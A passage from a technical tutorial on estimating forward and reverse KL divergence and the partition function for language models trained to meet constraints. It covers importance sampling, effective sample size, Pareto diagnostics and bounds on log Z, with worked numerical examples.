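In practice, Ẑ replaces Z. In the three-bit example with the base model as proposal, π/q for the masked decoder is 2, 2 and 4 on the acceptable strings, while P/(Zq) is 8/3 on each. The absolute differences are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. Their sum, divided by eight and then halved, gives a total variation distance of 1/6, or 0.167. The distance is 0.625 for the base model and 0.667 for the generator that always writes 001. These two are almost equally bad by this measure, although the forward KL divergence is 0.981 for the base model and infinite for the generator that always writes 001.

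Forbidden texts can contribute to this average, because π(x)/q(x) can be positive where P(x) is zero. The proposal must therefore cover every text that has positive probability under either the generator or the target. Using the generator itself as the proposal is risky with this formula. If the generator always writes 001, the formula with the correct Z returns 1/3, half the true distance, because the sample never contains the two missing strings. An equivalent expression avoids this problem. The total probability by which π exceeds p equals the total by which it falls short elsewhere, so TV(p, π) is also the average of max(0, 1 − p(x)/π(x)) over texts from π. This gives the correct 2/3, but it needs a value of Z from another source.

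Korbak and colleagues track a related quantity during training, the average absolute difference between P(x)/q(x) and Z·π(x)/q(x), and equate it with twice the total variation distance. By their own definitions, it is 2Z times the distance. This factor is constant within one experiment, so the distance still falls when the curve falls. But for a constraint with Z near 0.002, the curve's height is only about 0.004 times the distance, and curves for different constraints are not comparable.

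### The running average of Z and the choice of proposal

Khalifa and colleagues need the estimate during training as well as afterwards. Their method, KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient training, lowers the forward KL directly. It draws texts from a proposal and changes the generator's parameters to raise each text's log probability in proportion to its weight P(x)/q(x). The update doesn't require Z, because Z is a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. However, the method needs a good proposal. The proposal starts as the base model, so if the constraint requires a rare word, nearly all the texts drawn at first have weight zero and contribute nothing to the update.

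The remedy is to replace the proposal with the generator once the generator is closer to the target. Iteration i, counting from 0, works as follows.

1. Draw K texts from the current proposal and update the generator on them.
2. Average their weights to get a fresh estimate Ẑᵢ.
3. Update the running average: Z_avg ← (i·Z_avg + Ẑᵢ)/(i + 1).
4. Use Z_avg and the K texts to estimate both KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q).
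5. If the first estimate is lower, copy the generator into the proposal.

Z depends only on the base model and the constraints, so it stays the same while the generator and the proposal change. Every batch therefore gives an estimate of the same number, and the average over the whole run remains unbiased. This average gives every iteration equal weight, although Khalifa and colleagues call it a moving average, so early noise fades slowly. With 512 texts per iteration and a word found in one text out of a thousand, the first 100 iterations would contain only about 51 useful texts if the proposal had not yet changed. The relative error would then be 14%. Even if the next 100 iterations had no error, the average over all 200 would still have an error of 7%. Weighting each batch by its precision would use the later texts better.

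Although Z_avg appears in both estimates in step 4, it has no influence on the decision. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels −log Z_avg and leaves a positive multiple of

Σ wₖ log [q(xₖ)/π(xₖ)],

summed over the K texts. The generator replaces the proposal when this sum is negative. In other words, it has to give the heavily weighted texts more probability than the proposal does. In the printed algorithm those are the very texts that the generator was just trained on, and the update in step 1 pushes this same sum downwards. The test therefore leans towards replacement, and a fresh batch would make it fairer. Kruszewski and colleagues describe the intention more strictly, as replacing the proposal only when one is confident that the divergence has improved.

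Z_avg affects the value in the training log, sometimes badly, because the formula in step 4 divides the weighted sum by K·Z_avg rather than by the batch's own total weight. Suppose that the generator matches the target perfectly, that −log Z is 6.9 and that Z_avg is correct. Then log(P/π) is −6.9 for every acceptable text. A batch whose average weight is 20% too low gives 6.9 − 0.8 · 6.9, or about 1.4 nats, although the true divergence is zero. A batch whose average weight is 20% too high gives about −1.4 nats. Dividing the sum by the batch's own total weight, while keeping Z_avg inside the logarithm, gives 0 in both cases. Jumps of a nat or so between neighbouring points of a training curve can therefore be an artifact of the formula.

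To test whether replacing the proposal helps, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use "US", "Paris" or "Vampire", which they list as occurring in about one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They ran each word with three random seeds for 10,000 updates. Training converged much faster with replacement than with a fixed proposal, especially for rarer words. The results were similar whether they used the forward KL or the total variation distance to decide when to replace the proposal. Z doesn't cancel in the total variation distance, so that version of the test does depend on the running average.

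The estimate of Z is also used in training. Korbak and colleagues subtract Z·π(x)/q(x) from each weight before the update, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. With 256 texts per batch, the method reached a 50% rate for "amazing" after about a million texts when it used the subtraction, and never reached that rate without it.

### Models with a prompt

So far the generator has written texts from nothing. A translation model or a chatbot writes in response to a context c, such as a source sentence or a question, and the target differs from one context to the next. In their work on translation, summarization and code, Korbak and colleagues define a separate score for each context, P_c(x) = a(x|c)·b(x, c), where b is 1 if the output x is acceptable for c and 0 if not. Each context has its own partition function Z_c, and the reported number is the average of the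 divergences over contexts:

E_c[KL(p_c‖π)] = E_c[−log Z_c + (1/Z_c) · E_q[(P_c(x)/q(x|c)) · log (P_c(x)/π(x|c))]].

They draw N contexts and M outputs for each, with the generator itself as proposal, and estimate every Z_c from its own M outputs.

Z now matters for training too, because it is no longer a single constant factor. Without division by Z_c, contexts in which the constraint is easy to meet would dominate the updates. Korbak and colleagues tested this by replacing every Z_c with a single running average. The simplified version did clearly worse and became unstable on summarization, but it did almost as well as the full version on code generation, where Z_c varied less between contexts.

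The check also has to compare the numbers prompt by prompt, because the pooled base-model rate gives only a lower bound on the average divergence. For two prompts with rates of 50% and 0.5%, the average of −log Z_c is 3.0 nats, but the pooled rate of about 25% gives 1.4. The gap widens as the prompts' rates differ more.

The bias discussed above becomes serious here, because M is small and adding contexts doesn't reduce it. When the generator is its own proposal, the estimate for one context simplifies to

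log M + Σ vⱼ log vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the share of output j in the total weight of the M outputs. The sum is never positive, so the estimate cannot exceed log M. Korbak and colleagues trained their translation model with 32 outputs per sentence, for which the ceiling is 3.5 nats. The original model met their constraint, writing number words as digits, in only 0.6% of cases, so its true average divergence was at least 5.1 nats if that rate also holds for sampled translations. An evaluation with 32 outputs could not have registered it.

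If the 0.6% rate at that point applied equally to every sentence, more than four out of five would have no acceptable translation among 32, making the estimate of Z_c zero and its logarithm infinite. Korbak and colleagues add a small constant ε to Z_c for stability. With ε in the formula above, such a sentence contributes −log ε, a large number that depends on the arbitrary choice of ε. Their printed algorithm multiplies everything by the weights, so the same sentence contributes 0 there, as a perfect match would (taking 0·log 0 as 0, as usual). The reported fall of the divergence by almost half is hard to interpret without knowing M and how these cases were handled. It is safer to report how many contexts had no acceptable output and to draw more samples for those.

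Two of the printed formulas also have omissions. In the derivation for conditional models, one line omits the factor 1/Z_c, which the next line restores. The formula for the divergence from the base model, KL(π‖a), lacks its logarithm, so it averages the ratio π(x|c)/a(x|c) instead of the ratio's logarithm. Taken literally, it would give 1 for an unchanged model, whose divergence is 0, and 3 for the masked decoder in the three-bit example, whose divergence is 1.04 nats. The error is probably in the typesetting rather than the code, but anyone who implements the measure from the paper will need to add the logarithm.

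## When can an importance-sampling estimate be trusted?

Suppose a constraint requires a word that occurs in one of every 10,000 base-model texts, the frequency that Khalifa and colleagues list for "Vampire". A batch of 512 texts from the base model then has a 0.9999^512, or 95%, chance of containing no acceptable text. All the weights in such a batch are zero, so Ẑ is zero and the divergence formula gives no usable value. Most of the other batches contain exactly one acceptable text, so Ẑ is 1/512, about twenty times too high. Ẑ is unbiased, so it is correct on average over many batches, but no single batch of this size can give a value near the true one.

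### How many texts are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an importance-sampling estimate needs roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) draws, where p is the target and q the proposal. If s is the typical fluctuation of log [p(x)/q(x)] over texts x drawn from the target, then exp(KL + a few times s) draws are enough and exp(KL − a few times s) are too few. They prove much the same for self-normalized estimates.

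If the proposal is the base model and the constraint is pointwise, p(x)/a(x) equals 1/Z for every acceptable text. The log ratio is therefore constant across these texts, the divergence is −log Z, and the rule gives a sample size of 1/Z, or 10,000 draws for "Vampire". This is only the order of magnitude at which the method starts to work, because 10,000 draws contain one acceptable text on average, and about 37% of samples that size contain none.

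Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate of Z converges if and only if the ratio p(x)/q(x), taken over texts from the target, becomes negligible compared with the number of draws N. With the base model as the proposal, this means that N·Z, the expected number of acceptable texts, must grow without limit. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one text with "Vampire", and a million to reduce the error in Ẑ to 10%.

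A better proposal needs far fewer draws. For the best fine-tuned GPT-2 of Kruszewski and colleagues, which has an estimated forward KL of 1.47 nats on the "amazing" task, the rule gives about 4 draws. For the base model it gives between 200 and 1,000, depending on which published frequency of the word is right. But applying the rule requires knowing KL(p‖q), which is the number we are trying to estimate if the proposal is the generator under evaluation. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that this limits the practical use of their theorem.

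### Why longer texts need more draws

A language model's probability for a text is a product over tokens, so the importance weight is a product too:

P(x)/q(x) = b(x) · Π a(xₜ|x₍<ₜ₎)/q(xₜ|x₍<ₜ₎),

where b(x) is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for others. Small differences between the two models multiply. The logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term per token, so its spread grows with length, and the weights themselves become exponentially more uneven.

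Chatterjee and Diaconis work through an example that we can read as a very simple language model. Each "text" is a row of coin flips, with a fair coin for the proposal and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time for the target. The divergence is 0.082 nats per flip, so the rule gives about 60 draws for 50 flips, 3,700 for 100 and 14 million for 200. With 100 flips, a typical draw from the proposal has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016, although the average weight is 1. Nearly all of that average comes from rows with about 70 heads, which a fair coin almost never produces.

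Suppose a fine-tuned generator diverges from the target by 0.05 nats per token. Over 40 tokens, about the length in the GPT-2 experiments, the divergence totals 2 nats and the rule gives 7 draws. Over 500 tokens, a normal length for a chatbot's answer, it totals 25 nats and the rule gives 70 billion draws.

Under a pointwise constraint, the base model does not have this problem as a proposal, because its weights are 0 or 1 at any length. Its only difficulty is that its samples seldom meet the constraint, so the choice is between using it and using a proposal that meets the constraint more often but has weights that are hard to average.

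Reinforcement learning for language models involves the same product. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, describe the usual remedy, weighting each token by its own ratio instead of forming the product. This makes training updates more stable but does not help estimate Z, because a single token's ratio averages 1 under q whatever the constraint is.

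### A generator that misses half of the target

In the cases so far, an insufficient sample looked insufficient, but it can also look perfect, which is worse. Kim and colleagues saw that Gemma-2B, when prompted to use "amazing", tended to put the word near the beginning of a text. In a hypothetical extreme version of this habit, texts with the word early make up half of the target's probability mass, and the generator reproduces them in the right proportions. Texts with the word late make up the other half, and the generator gives them a combined probability of 0.000001.

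For early-word texts, p(x)/π(x) is almost exactly 1/2. For late-word texts it is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000. The forward KL is therefore

½ log(½) + ½ log(500,000) = −0.35 + 6.56 = 6.21 nats.

Suppose we estimate this number from a sample of 10,000 of the generator's own texts. No late-word text appears in 99% of such samples, and nearly all the others contain just one.

| | Typical sample (99%) | Sample with one late-word text | Exact value |
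|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of Z | 0.5 Z | 50.5 Z | Z |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 9.1 nats | 6.2 nats |

In a typical sample all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, is at its maximum, and the estimated standard error and divergence are both zero. Repeating the run doesn't help much, since there is a 90% chance that ten runs would all agree perfectly. The estimate of Z is still unbiased, but only because one text in a million has a weight a million times larger than the others.

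The rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis is also misleading here without the range around it. The log ratio is −0.7 for half of the target and 13.1 for the other half, so it fluctuates by 6.9 around its mean of 6.21. The upper end of the range is therefore exp(13.1), or 500,000 draws, whereas exp(6.21) is only 500, which would make 10,000 draws seem ample. The condition of Beh and colleagues leads directly to the same number, because the ratio is 500,000 on half of the target and the number of draws has to be much larger than the ratio.

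The same problem occurs in real generators, although they rarely divide the target so cleanly and their weights vary on the part they cover. If a generator almost never produces outputs from some region, that region is missing from its samples and so from every quantity computed from them. The generator that always writes 001 in the three-bit example is the extreme case. Its samples give equal weights, the largest possible effective sample size and an estimated divergence of 0, but the true divergence is infinite.

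### Estimating Z twice

A typical sample from the half-missing generator gives half the correct value of Z. We can't detect this error from the sample alone, but we can with the earlier check against the base model, since Z is the same for every proposal. Suppose one base-model text in a hundred contains the word. Ten thousand draws from the base model then give an estimate of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.001. The generator's own texts give 0.005, which is five standard errors lower. Dividing the generator's estimate by the base model's gives the share of the target that the generator's sample covers, here one half. For the generator that always writes 001, the estimates are 1/8 from the generator and 3/8 from the base model, so the share is one third.

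The comparison works only if the base model produces enough acceptable texts. With h acceptable texts, the estimate has a relative error of about 1/√h, so detecting a missing share m at two standard errors takes about 4/m² of them. Detecting a missing half takes 16 acceptable texts, a missing tenth takes 400, and a missing hundredth takes 40,000. For a word as rare as "Vampire", only about one draw in 10,000 is acceptable, so detecting even a missing half takes 160,000 draws. The two million draws that took Dang and colleagues about two hours would contain about 200 acceptable texts, enough to detect a missing share of about 14%.

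The same base-model texts can also be used to estimate the divergence. Each of the hundred acceptable texts is an exact draw from the target, and the word will appear late in about fifty of them. Averaging log [p(x)/π(x)] over all hundred gives about 6.2 nats with an error of 0.7, which is imprecise but far from zero.

The two proposals can also be combined. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) describes a scheme that draws a fixed number of samples from each proposal and divides by the average of their densities. With 5,000 texts from each model, the denominator is ½a(x) + ½π(x), so no weight can exceed 2. Early-word texts get weights of about 0.01 and late-word texts about 2. The effective sample size falls to about 100, which is correct because the sample contains only about 25 texts from the half that the generator misses.

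Agreement between two proposals is reassuring only if they are likely to fail in different places. Two generators trained by the same method with different random seeds may both avoid late-word texts, and their estimates of Z would then agree but be wrong. The base model, sampled without truncation, is the safest second proposal because it gives every acceptable text positive probability. If enough of its samples are acceptable, plain counting may even be the better method. For Gaussian distributions, Beh and colleagues find that an optimized proposal considerably reduces the sample size at which the estimate starts to converge, but their analysis suggests that when both methods converge, plain counting may do so faster.

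### What effective sample size measures

Researchers most often check importance weights with the effective sample size (ESS). In principle it is the number of exact target samples that would give an equally precise estimate. Nobody can usually compute the variances in that definition, so software uses the formula

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²,

which equals N for equal weights and falls towards 1 as one weight dominates.

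When the proposal covers the target, the formula can be very informative. In the biographies example, the fitted weights are 12.5 for women and 1 for everyone else, so the 20,000 texts from the base model have an effective sample size of about 5,500. Among the biographies of scientists, about 18 women account for half the total weight and about 220 men for the rest, so the effective sample size is only 67, which is consistent with the six-point error found earlier.

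With weights of 0 and 1, the effective sample size is the number of acceptable texts. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with a normal distribution restricted to values at least five standard deviations above the mean. Only about one draw in 3.5 million falls in that range. Many small samples contain no such draw, and the formula then gives 0/0, so the curve in the book's plot has no values for small N. A script that skips undefined values would average only over the runs with at least one draw in the range.

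Elvira and colleagues retrace how the formula came out of the original definition and find several questionable steps. The derivation ignores the bias of self-normalized estimates, approximates two averages by truncated series, and at one stage assumes that Z is 1. Three consequences matter for measuring the forward KL:

- The result always lies between 1 and N. An estimate with infinite variance should have an effective sample size of 0, but the formula cannot return less than 1.
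- The formula ignores the quantity being averaged. Elvira and colleagues show a case in which proposal and target are identical, so the effective sample size is N, while the relative error for a rare event grows without limit. In the forward KL, the quantity is log [p(x)/π(x)], which is largest on exactly the texts that the generator neglects.
- It also ignores the texts themselves. A sample of 10,000 copies of one sentence with equal weights scores 10,000.

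An estimate can be good even when the formula gives a low value. Elvira and colleagues show this by estimating the mean of a normal distribution from a somewhat wider proposal. The formula gives less than the true effective sample size, because a wider proposal suits that particular average. They suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being averaged before applying the formula. This corrects the second problem in the list, but texts missing from the sample still have no effect on the result.

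A variant of effective sample size from *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses a KL divergence instead of squared weights. It divides N by exp(D), where D is the divergence of the normalized weights from equal weights. When the generator is its own proposal, D is identical to the estimate of the forward KL. A high value of this effective sample size therefore can't independently support a small forward KL estimated from the generator's own texts, because it is calculated from that same estimate. The ordinary formula isn't identical to the KL estimate, but it uses the same weights, so it gives no independent support either.

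### Variance, the largest weight and the Pareto tail

The estimated standard error of Ẑ is no more reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the estimated variance is probably below the tolerance. Since some problems need far more draws than others, a test that passes all of them at the same size cannot be valid. The sample size in their theorem is astronomically large, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle. Their simulation with 100 coin flips shows the problem in practice. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from the first draw to the millionth and gave a false picture of the actual error.

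They propose replacing it with the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, with a threshold of, for example, 0.01. When the problem was counting paths through a ten-by-ten grid, the share was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000. But they also construct a case, almost the same as the half-missing generator, in which the test fails. Nearly every draw has a weight of 1/2, and a single rare outcome carries the other half of the target's probability. For the generator above, the largest share in a typical sample of 10,000 is 0.0001, far below the threshold, so the sample passes the test.

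The Pareto diagnostic uses the largest weights to estimate how heavy the upper tail of the weight distribution is. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails, to the M largest of N weights, where M is the smaller of N/5 and 3√N. Its shape parameter k is larger for heavier tails. The mean and variance are both finite if k is below 0.5, only the mean is finite if k is between 0.5 and 1, and both are infinite if k is 1 or more. In their simulations, replacing the largest weights with values from the fitted curve gave usable estimates up to a fitted k of about 0.7. Above that, convergence was impractically slow and the error estimates were unreliable.

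In the documentation of loo, an R package that implements the method, the threshold now depends on the sample size N. It is the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀ N, and above it the package's effective sample size is too optimistic. The threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.63 for a batch of 512, and 0.7 for about 2,200 draws or more.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) applies k to variational inference, where one fits a simple distribution to a complicated target. This closely resembles evaluating a generator, but texts are discrete, while most statistical applications involve continuous quantities. If texts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so as long as the proposal covers the target, there is a largest weight and the variance is finite. A high k then means that the tail looks heavy at the current sample size, which is still a useful warning. When the proposal is the base model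 and the constraint is pointwise, k is meaningless, because weights of 0 and 1 have no tail. In a typical sample from the half-missing generator, all the weights are equal, so there is no tail to fit and k gives no warning.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend also computing k for the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest. This is worth doing for a forward KL estimate because the logarithm adds its own extreme values to those of the weights.

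Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that any diagnostic that depends on an accurate importance-sampling estimate is unlikely to reveal that the estimate is inaccurate. To find a region of the target distribution that the generator's sample misses, we need texts from outside that sample.

### Upper and lower bounds on log Z

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use such outside texts to enclose log Z between two bounds. With a single text per estimate, the two bounds are

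average of log [P(x)/q(x)] over texts from q = log Z − KL(q‖p),

average of log [P(x)/q(x)] over texts from p = log Z + KL(p‖q).

Because a KL divergence is never negative, the first average is at most log Z and the second is at least log Z. Averaging K weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. For the lower bound, all K texts come from the proposal, while for the upper bound, one is an exact sample from the target and the other K − 1 come from the proposal. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows.

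The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. If we computed it for the half-missing generator using one of the generator's own texts instead, every weight would again be Z/2. Both bounds would then equal log Z − 0.69, and we would wrongly conclude that we knew log Z precisely. With exact samples and K = 1,000, the lower bound is still about log Z − 0.69, but the upper bound is log Z + 2.76, and the gap of 3.4 nats shows that something is wrong.

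Zhao and colleagues stress that a single exact sample is enough, and the bound does hold on average over such samples. But in our example, the sample has an even chance of being an early-word text, in which case we learn nothing from that run. The chance that ten exact samples would all miss the late-word half is only about one in a thousand.

Simple bounds of this kind become tight only at very large K if the proposal is poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore use sequential Monte Carlo, which corrects the texts while they are being written:

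1. Start K texts and extend each by one token from the proposal.
2. Give each partial text a weight. The weight is the base model's probability for the new token divided by the proposal's, multiplied by the change in a learned score, the "twist", which predicts how well the finished text will meet the constraint.
3. Resample the K partial texts in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones are copied and hopeless ones disappear.
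4. Repeat until the texts are complete. At the last token, use the actual constraint in place of the prediction.
5. Multiply together the average weights of all the steps. The product is the estimate of Z.

The estimate is unbiased even if the twists are bad, because the last step uses the actual constraint, but bad twists make it noisy. The average logarithm of the estimate gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the procedure includes the exact target sample among the K texts and copies it at least once at every resampling step. The gap between the bounds is at least as large as the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampler's output and the target, so it also limits how far the output can be from the target.

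The bounds were tested on TinyStories, a very small model trained on children's stories, with the constraint that a classifier must assign the story a probability above 99% of being toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to produce one exact sample. Simple importance sampling from the base model generally found no acceptable stories. With resampling, the base model gave tight bounds once K was large enough. When the twists also guided the choice of each token, the bounds became tight at a K orders of magnitude smaller, and resampling then made no difference.

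With log Z known, Zhao and colleagues could measure the forward KL of six generators on each of three tasks. Four generators follow twists learned in different ways, and two are fine-tuned models. One of the fine-tuned models was trained by distributional policy gradient (DPG), the method Khalifa and colleagues built on, and the other by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first task is the toxic-story task, which here weights each story by the classifier's probability instead of applying a threshold. The second is to write one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and the third is to write 15 tokens that lead up to 10 given ones.

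| Forward KL in nats | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Twists, reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| Twists, SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Twists, FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

On the first two tasks, exp(KL) is below 8 for every generator, so even estimates from the generators' own texts might have been adequate. For infilling, it ranges from 134 for DPG to about 400 million for FUDGE. With 10,000 of a generator's own texts per prompt, the estimate could not exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, so the three worst generators would look much closer to the target than they are.

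Zhao and colleagues avoided this limit because exact target samples are easy to get in infilling. They let the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as the given ending, which makes the first 15 an exact draw from the target for that ending. The forward KL can then be estimated as the unweighted average of log [P(x)/π(x)] over such draws, minus log Z.

This trick doesn't work for most constraints. When the constraint is a required word or a classifier's verdict, exact samples come from rejection sampling, and if that yields more than a few, the acceptance rate already gives a fair estimate of Z. The upper bound is therefore most useful in the narrow range where rejection sampling can produce a handful of exact samples but not hundreds. Zhao and colleagues also tried a stricter toxicity target for which they had no exact samples. They could still train a generator for it and print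 an example story, but they could not compute an upper bound.

Lower bounds are worth comparing even when they are the only bounds available. Ẑ is never negative and its average is Z, so it exceeds 20·Z with probability at most 1/20. If one proposal's estimate of log Z is 3 nats higher than another's (a factor of about 20 in Z), chance overestimation is unlikely to explain the gap, and the proposal with the lower estimate has probably missed most of the target.

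## What does the reverse KL divergence add, and when is it infinite?

The forward KL divergence is hard to estimate because it is an average over texts from the target. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p), is an average over texts from the generator, which are easy to draw, so it needs no importance weights. For a distributional constraint, we substitute p(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))/Z into the definition:

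KL(π‖p) = E_π[log π(x)/p(x)]

= E_π[log π(x)/a(x) − λ·φ(x) + log Z]

= KL(π‖a) − λ·E_π[φ] + log Z.

The first term is the generator's divergence from the base model, the second depends only on the generator's moments, and the third is a constant. We can estimate the sum by drawing texts from the generator, scoring each with both models and the features, averaging the results, and adding a single estimate of log Z.

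In the biographies example, λ is 2.53 and log Z is 0.62. The base model's divergence from itself is 0, and it writes about women 7.4% of the time, so its reverse KL is 0 − 2.53 · 0.074 + 0.62 = 0.43 nats. Its forward KL is 0.65 nats.

Long texts cause much less trouble here than in importance sampling, because we average the log ratio rather than its exponential. If the log ratio has a standard deviation of 5 nats, 10,000 texts give a standard error of 0.05 nats. As with the forward KL, ranking generators doesn't require Z.

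Korbak and colleagues derive the same decomposition for RLHF, where r(x)/β takes the place of λ·φ(x):

KL(π‖p) = log Z − (1/β) · E_π[r(x) − β log π(x)/a(x)].

The average on the right is the penalized reward that the training maximizes. Recording this reward during training therefore shows how the reverse KL changes. With β = 0.1, a rise of 0.05 in the penalized reward means the reverse KL has fallen by 0.5 nats. Measuring how far the model still is from its target also requires knowing Z.

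### Infinite values under a pointwise constraint

The reverse KL is infinite if the generator gives any probability to a text that violates the constraint, because p(x) is zero there. Ordinary language models always do this because they compute next-token probabilities with a softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so no token and no text has a probability of exactly zero. Go and colleagues had this problem when they required GPT-2 to use particular words. They could neither train a model on the reverse KL nor report it for the strict version of the target.

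The infinite value is correct but useless for comparing models, because a generator that violates the constraint in 0.1% of its texts gets the same score as one that violates it in 99.9%. A finite sample may also contain no violations, which makes the estimate finite. At a violation rate of 0.1%, this happens with 37% probability for a sample of 1,000 texts. The estimate is then roughly the reverse KL that the generator would have if its violating texts were discarded.

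If the sample contains violations, the result depends on how the script treats them. Some scripts skip texts with infinite terms. If the constraint is to include a word that appears in one of every thousand base model texts, every remaining term for the base model equals log Z. The estimate is then −6.9 nats, which makes the base model look better than any trained generator. Another common fix replaces the zero in b(x) with a small number ε, which adds log(1/ε) times the violation rate. With 10% violations, this adds 2.3 nats for ε = 10^−10 and 4.6 nats for ε = 10^−20, so the choice of ε can determine the result.

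Changing the target also makes the divergence finite. Go and colleagues did this in a second version of the task, which gives a reward of 1 to texts containing the word and 0 to others. The target is then proportional to a(x) exp(b(x)/β). At β = 0.1, the value they give for a different experiment, this makes texts with the word about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rest. By their word frequencies, "amazing" would appear in 96% of the target's texts, but "Wikileaks", which GPT-2 uses in eight texts out of a million, would appear in only 15%. A generator could match this softened target exactly and still be far from the original one.

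### Why papers report the divergence from the base model

The first term of the decomposition, KL(π‖a), avoids these difficulties because it is finite for ordinary models and requires neither Z nor λ. It is already available in RLHF, where training penalizes it. According to the RLHF Book lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, practitioners watch this number because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Khalifa and colleagues report it beside the moments and the forward KL. They add that it partly reflects diversity, since a generator that puts all its probability on a few texts is typically far from GPT-2.

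It does not measure distance from the target, however. The base model gets a perfect score of 0 without meeting any constraint. The decomposition gives the exact relation between the two quantities. Combining it with the earlier formula KL(p‖a) = λ·m − log Z, where m stands for the target's moments, gives

KL(π‖a) = KL(π‖p) + KL(p‖a) + λ·(E_π[φ] − m).

If a generator meets the constraints exactly, the last term is zero, leaving the earlier identity from Csiszár and Shields. Khalifa and colleagues call this identity Pythagorean because its divergences add like the squared sides of a right triangle. It also holds for pointwise constraints, where KL(p‖a) is −log Z.

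The masked decoder from the three-bit example always meets its constraint, so we can check the identity on it. With the probabilities given earlier,

KL(π‖a) = ½ log 2 + ½ log 4 = 1.040,

KL(π‖p) = ½ log ¾ + ½ log (3/2) = 0.059,

KL(p‖a) = log (8/3) = 0.981,

and 0.059 + 0.981 = 1.040. Most of the decoder's divergence from the base model is thus the unavoidable cost of the constraint, and only 0.059 nats are distortion.

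Real generators usually fall short of the requested moments, and the last term then lowers KL(π‖a). For example, two hypothetical biography generators could both have a KL(π‖a) of 0.9 nats. If the first writes about women 50% of the time, its reverse KL from the target is 0.25 nats. If the second does so only 36.7% of the time, the share that Khalifa and colleagues reached, its reverse KL is 0.59 nats.

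The effect is larger under a pointwise constraint. If a word appears in one in a thousand of the base model's texts, a generator that uses it in 57% of its texts must diverge from the base model by at least 3.3 nats, and one that always uses it by at least 6.9. A system's lower KL(π‖a) may therefore only show that it meets the constraint less often.

Even models with equal divergence can differ in quality. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare online training, where the model learns from its own fresh answers, with offline training on a fixed set of answers. On all four datasets, online training generally won more comparisons against a reference model at the same divergence from the starting model. This shows that the divergence measures how far a model has moved but not where it ended up, though a win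 rate doesn't measure distance from a target either.

### What the reverse KL forgives

Suppose a generator covers a share c of the target in the right proportions and never writes the rest. On the texts it does write, π(x) is p(x)/c, so the reverse KL is −log c. This is 0.11 nats if the generator drops a tenth of the target, log 2 (0.69 nats) if it drops half, and 4.6 nats if it drops 99%. The forward KL is infinite in all three cases. For the earlier half-missing generator, the forward KL is finite, but at 6.2 nats it is still nine times the reverse KL.

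A small reverse KL limits how much of the target the generator can miss, because at D nats it can have dropped at most a share 1 − e^−D of the target's probability. The masked decoder's reverse KL is 0.059 nats, so it has dropped at most 6%. A reverse KL of 1 nat would allow up to 63% to be missing.

This reassurance depends on a correct value of Z. If Z is estimated from the texts of the generator that misses half the target, log Z comes out 0.69 nats too low, which exactly cancels the penalty for the missing half. The estimate should therefore use the base model's texts.

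### Estimating the divergence between two models

KL(π‖a) compares two models that can both score any text, so its estimation is a simpler problem than those of the previous sections. Let x be a text from the generator and r = a(x)/π(x). The plain estimator averages −log r over the sampled texts. It is unbiased, but individual values can be negative although the divergence cannot, and if the two models are close, most of the average consists of positive and negative values cancelling out. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls this estimator k1 and compares it with two alternatives:

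- k2 = ½(log r)², which is never negative but biased.
- k3 = r − 1 − log r, which is never negative because log r is at most r − 1. It is unbiased if r averages 1, since the added term r − 1 then averages zero.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the means differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the true divergence was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that value, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.4 times. When the means differed by a full standard deviation, k3's standard deviation was only slightly lower than k1's (1.7 times the true value, compared with 2), and k2 was 25% too high on average. He concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, describe k3 as the most common of the three in reinforcement learning for language models, where developers apply it token by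 token.

k3 is a poor choice for constrained generators because the ratio r averages 1 only if the generator can produce every text the base model can. The masked decoder can't, and its ratios of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 average 3/8 over its samples, so k3 gives 0.415 nats instead of 1.040. For any generator that produces all the acceptable texts and no others, r averages Z and k3 is too low by 1 − Z, which is almost a full nat if the base model rarely satisfies the constraint.

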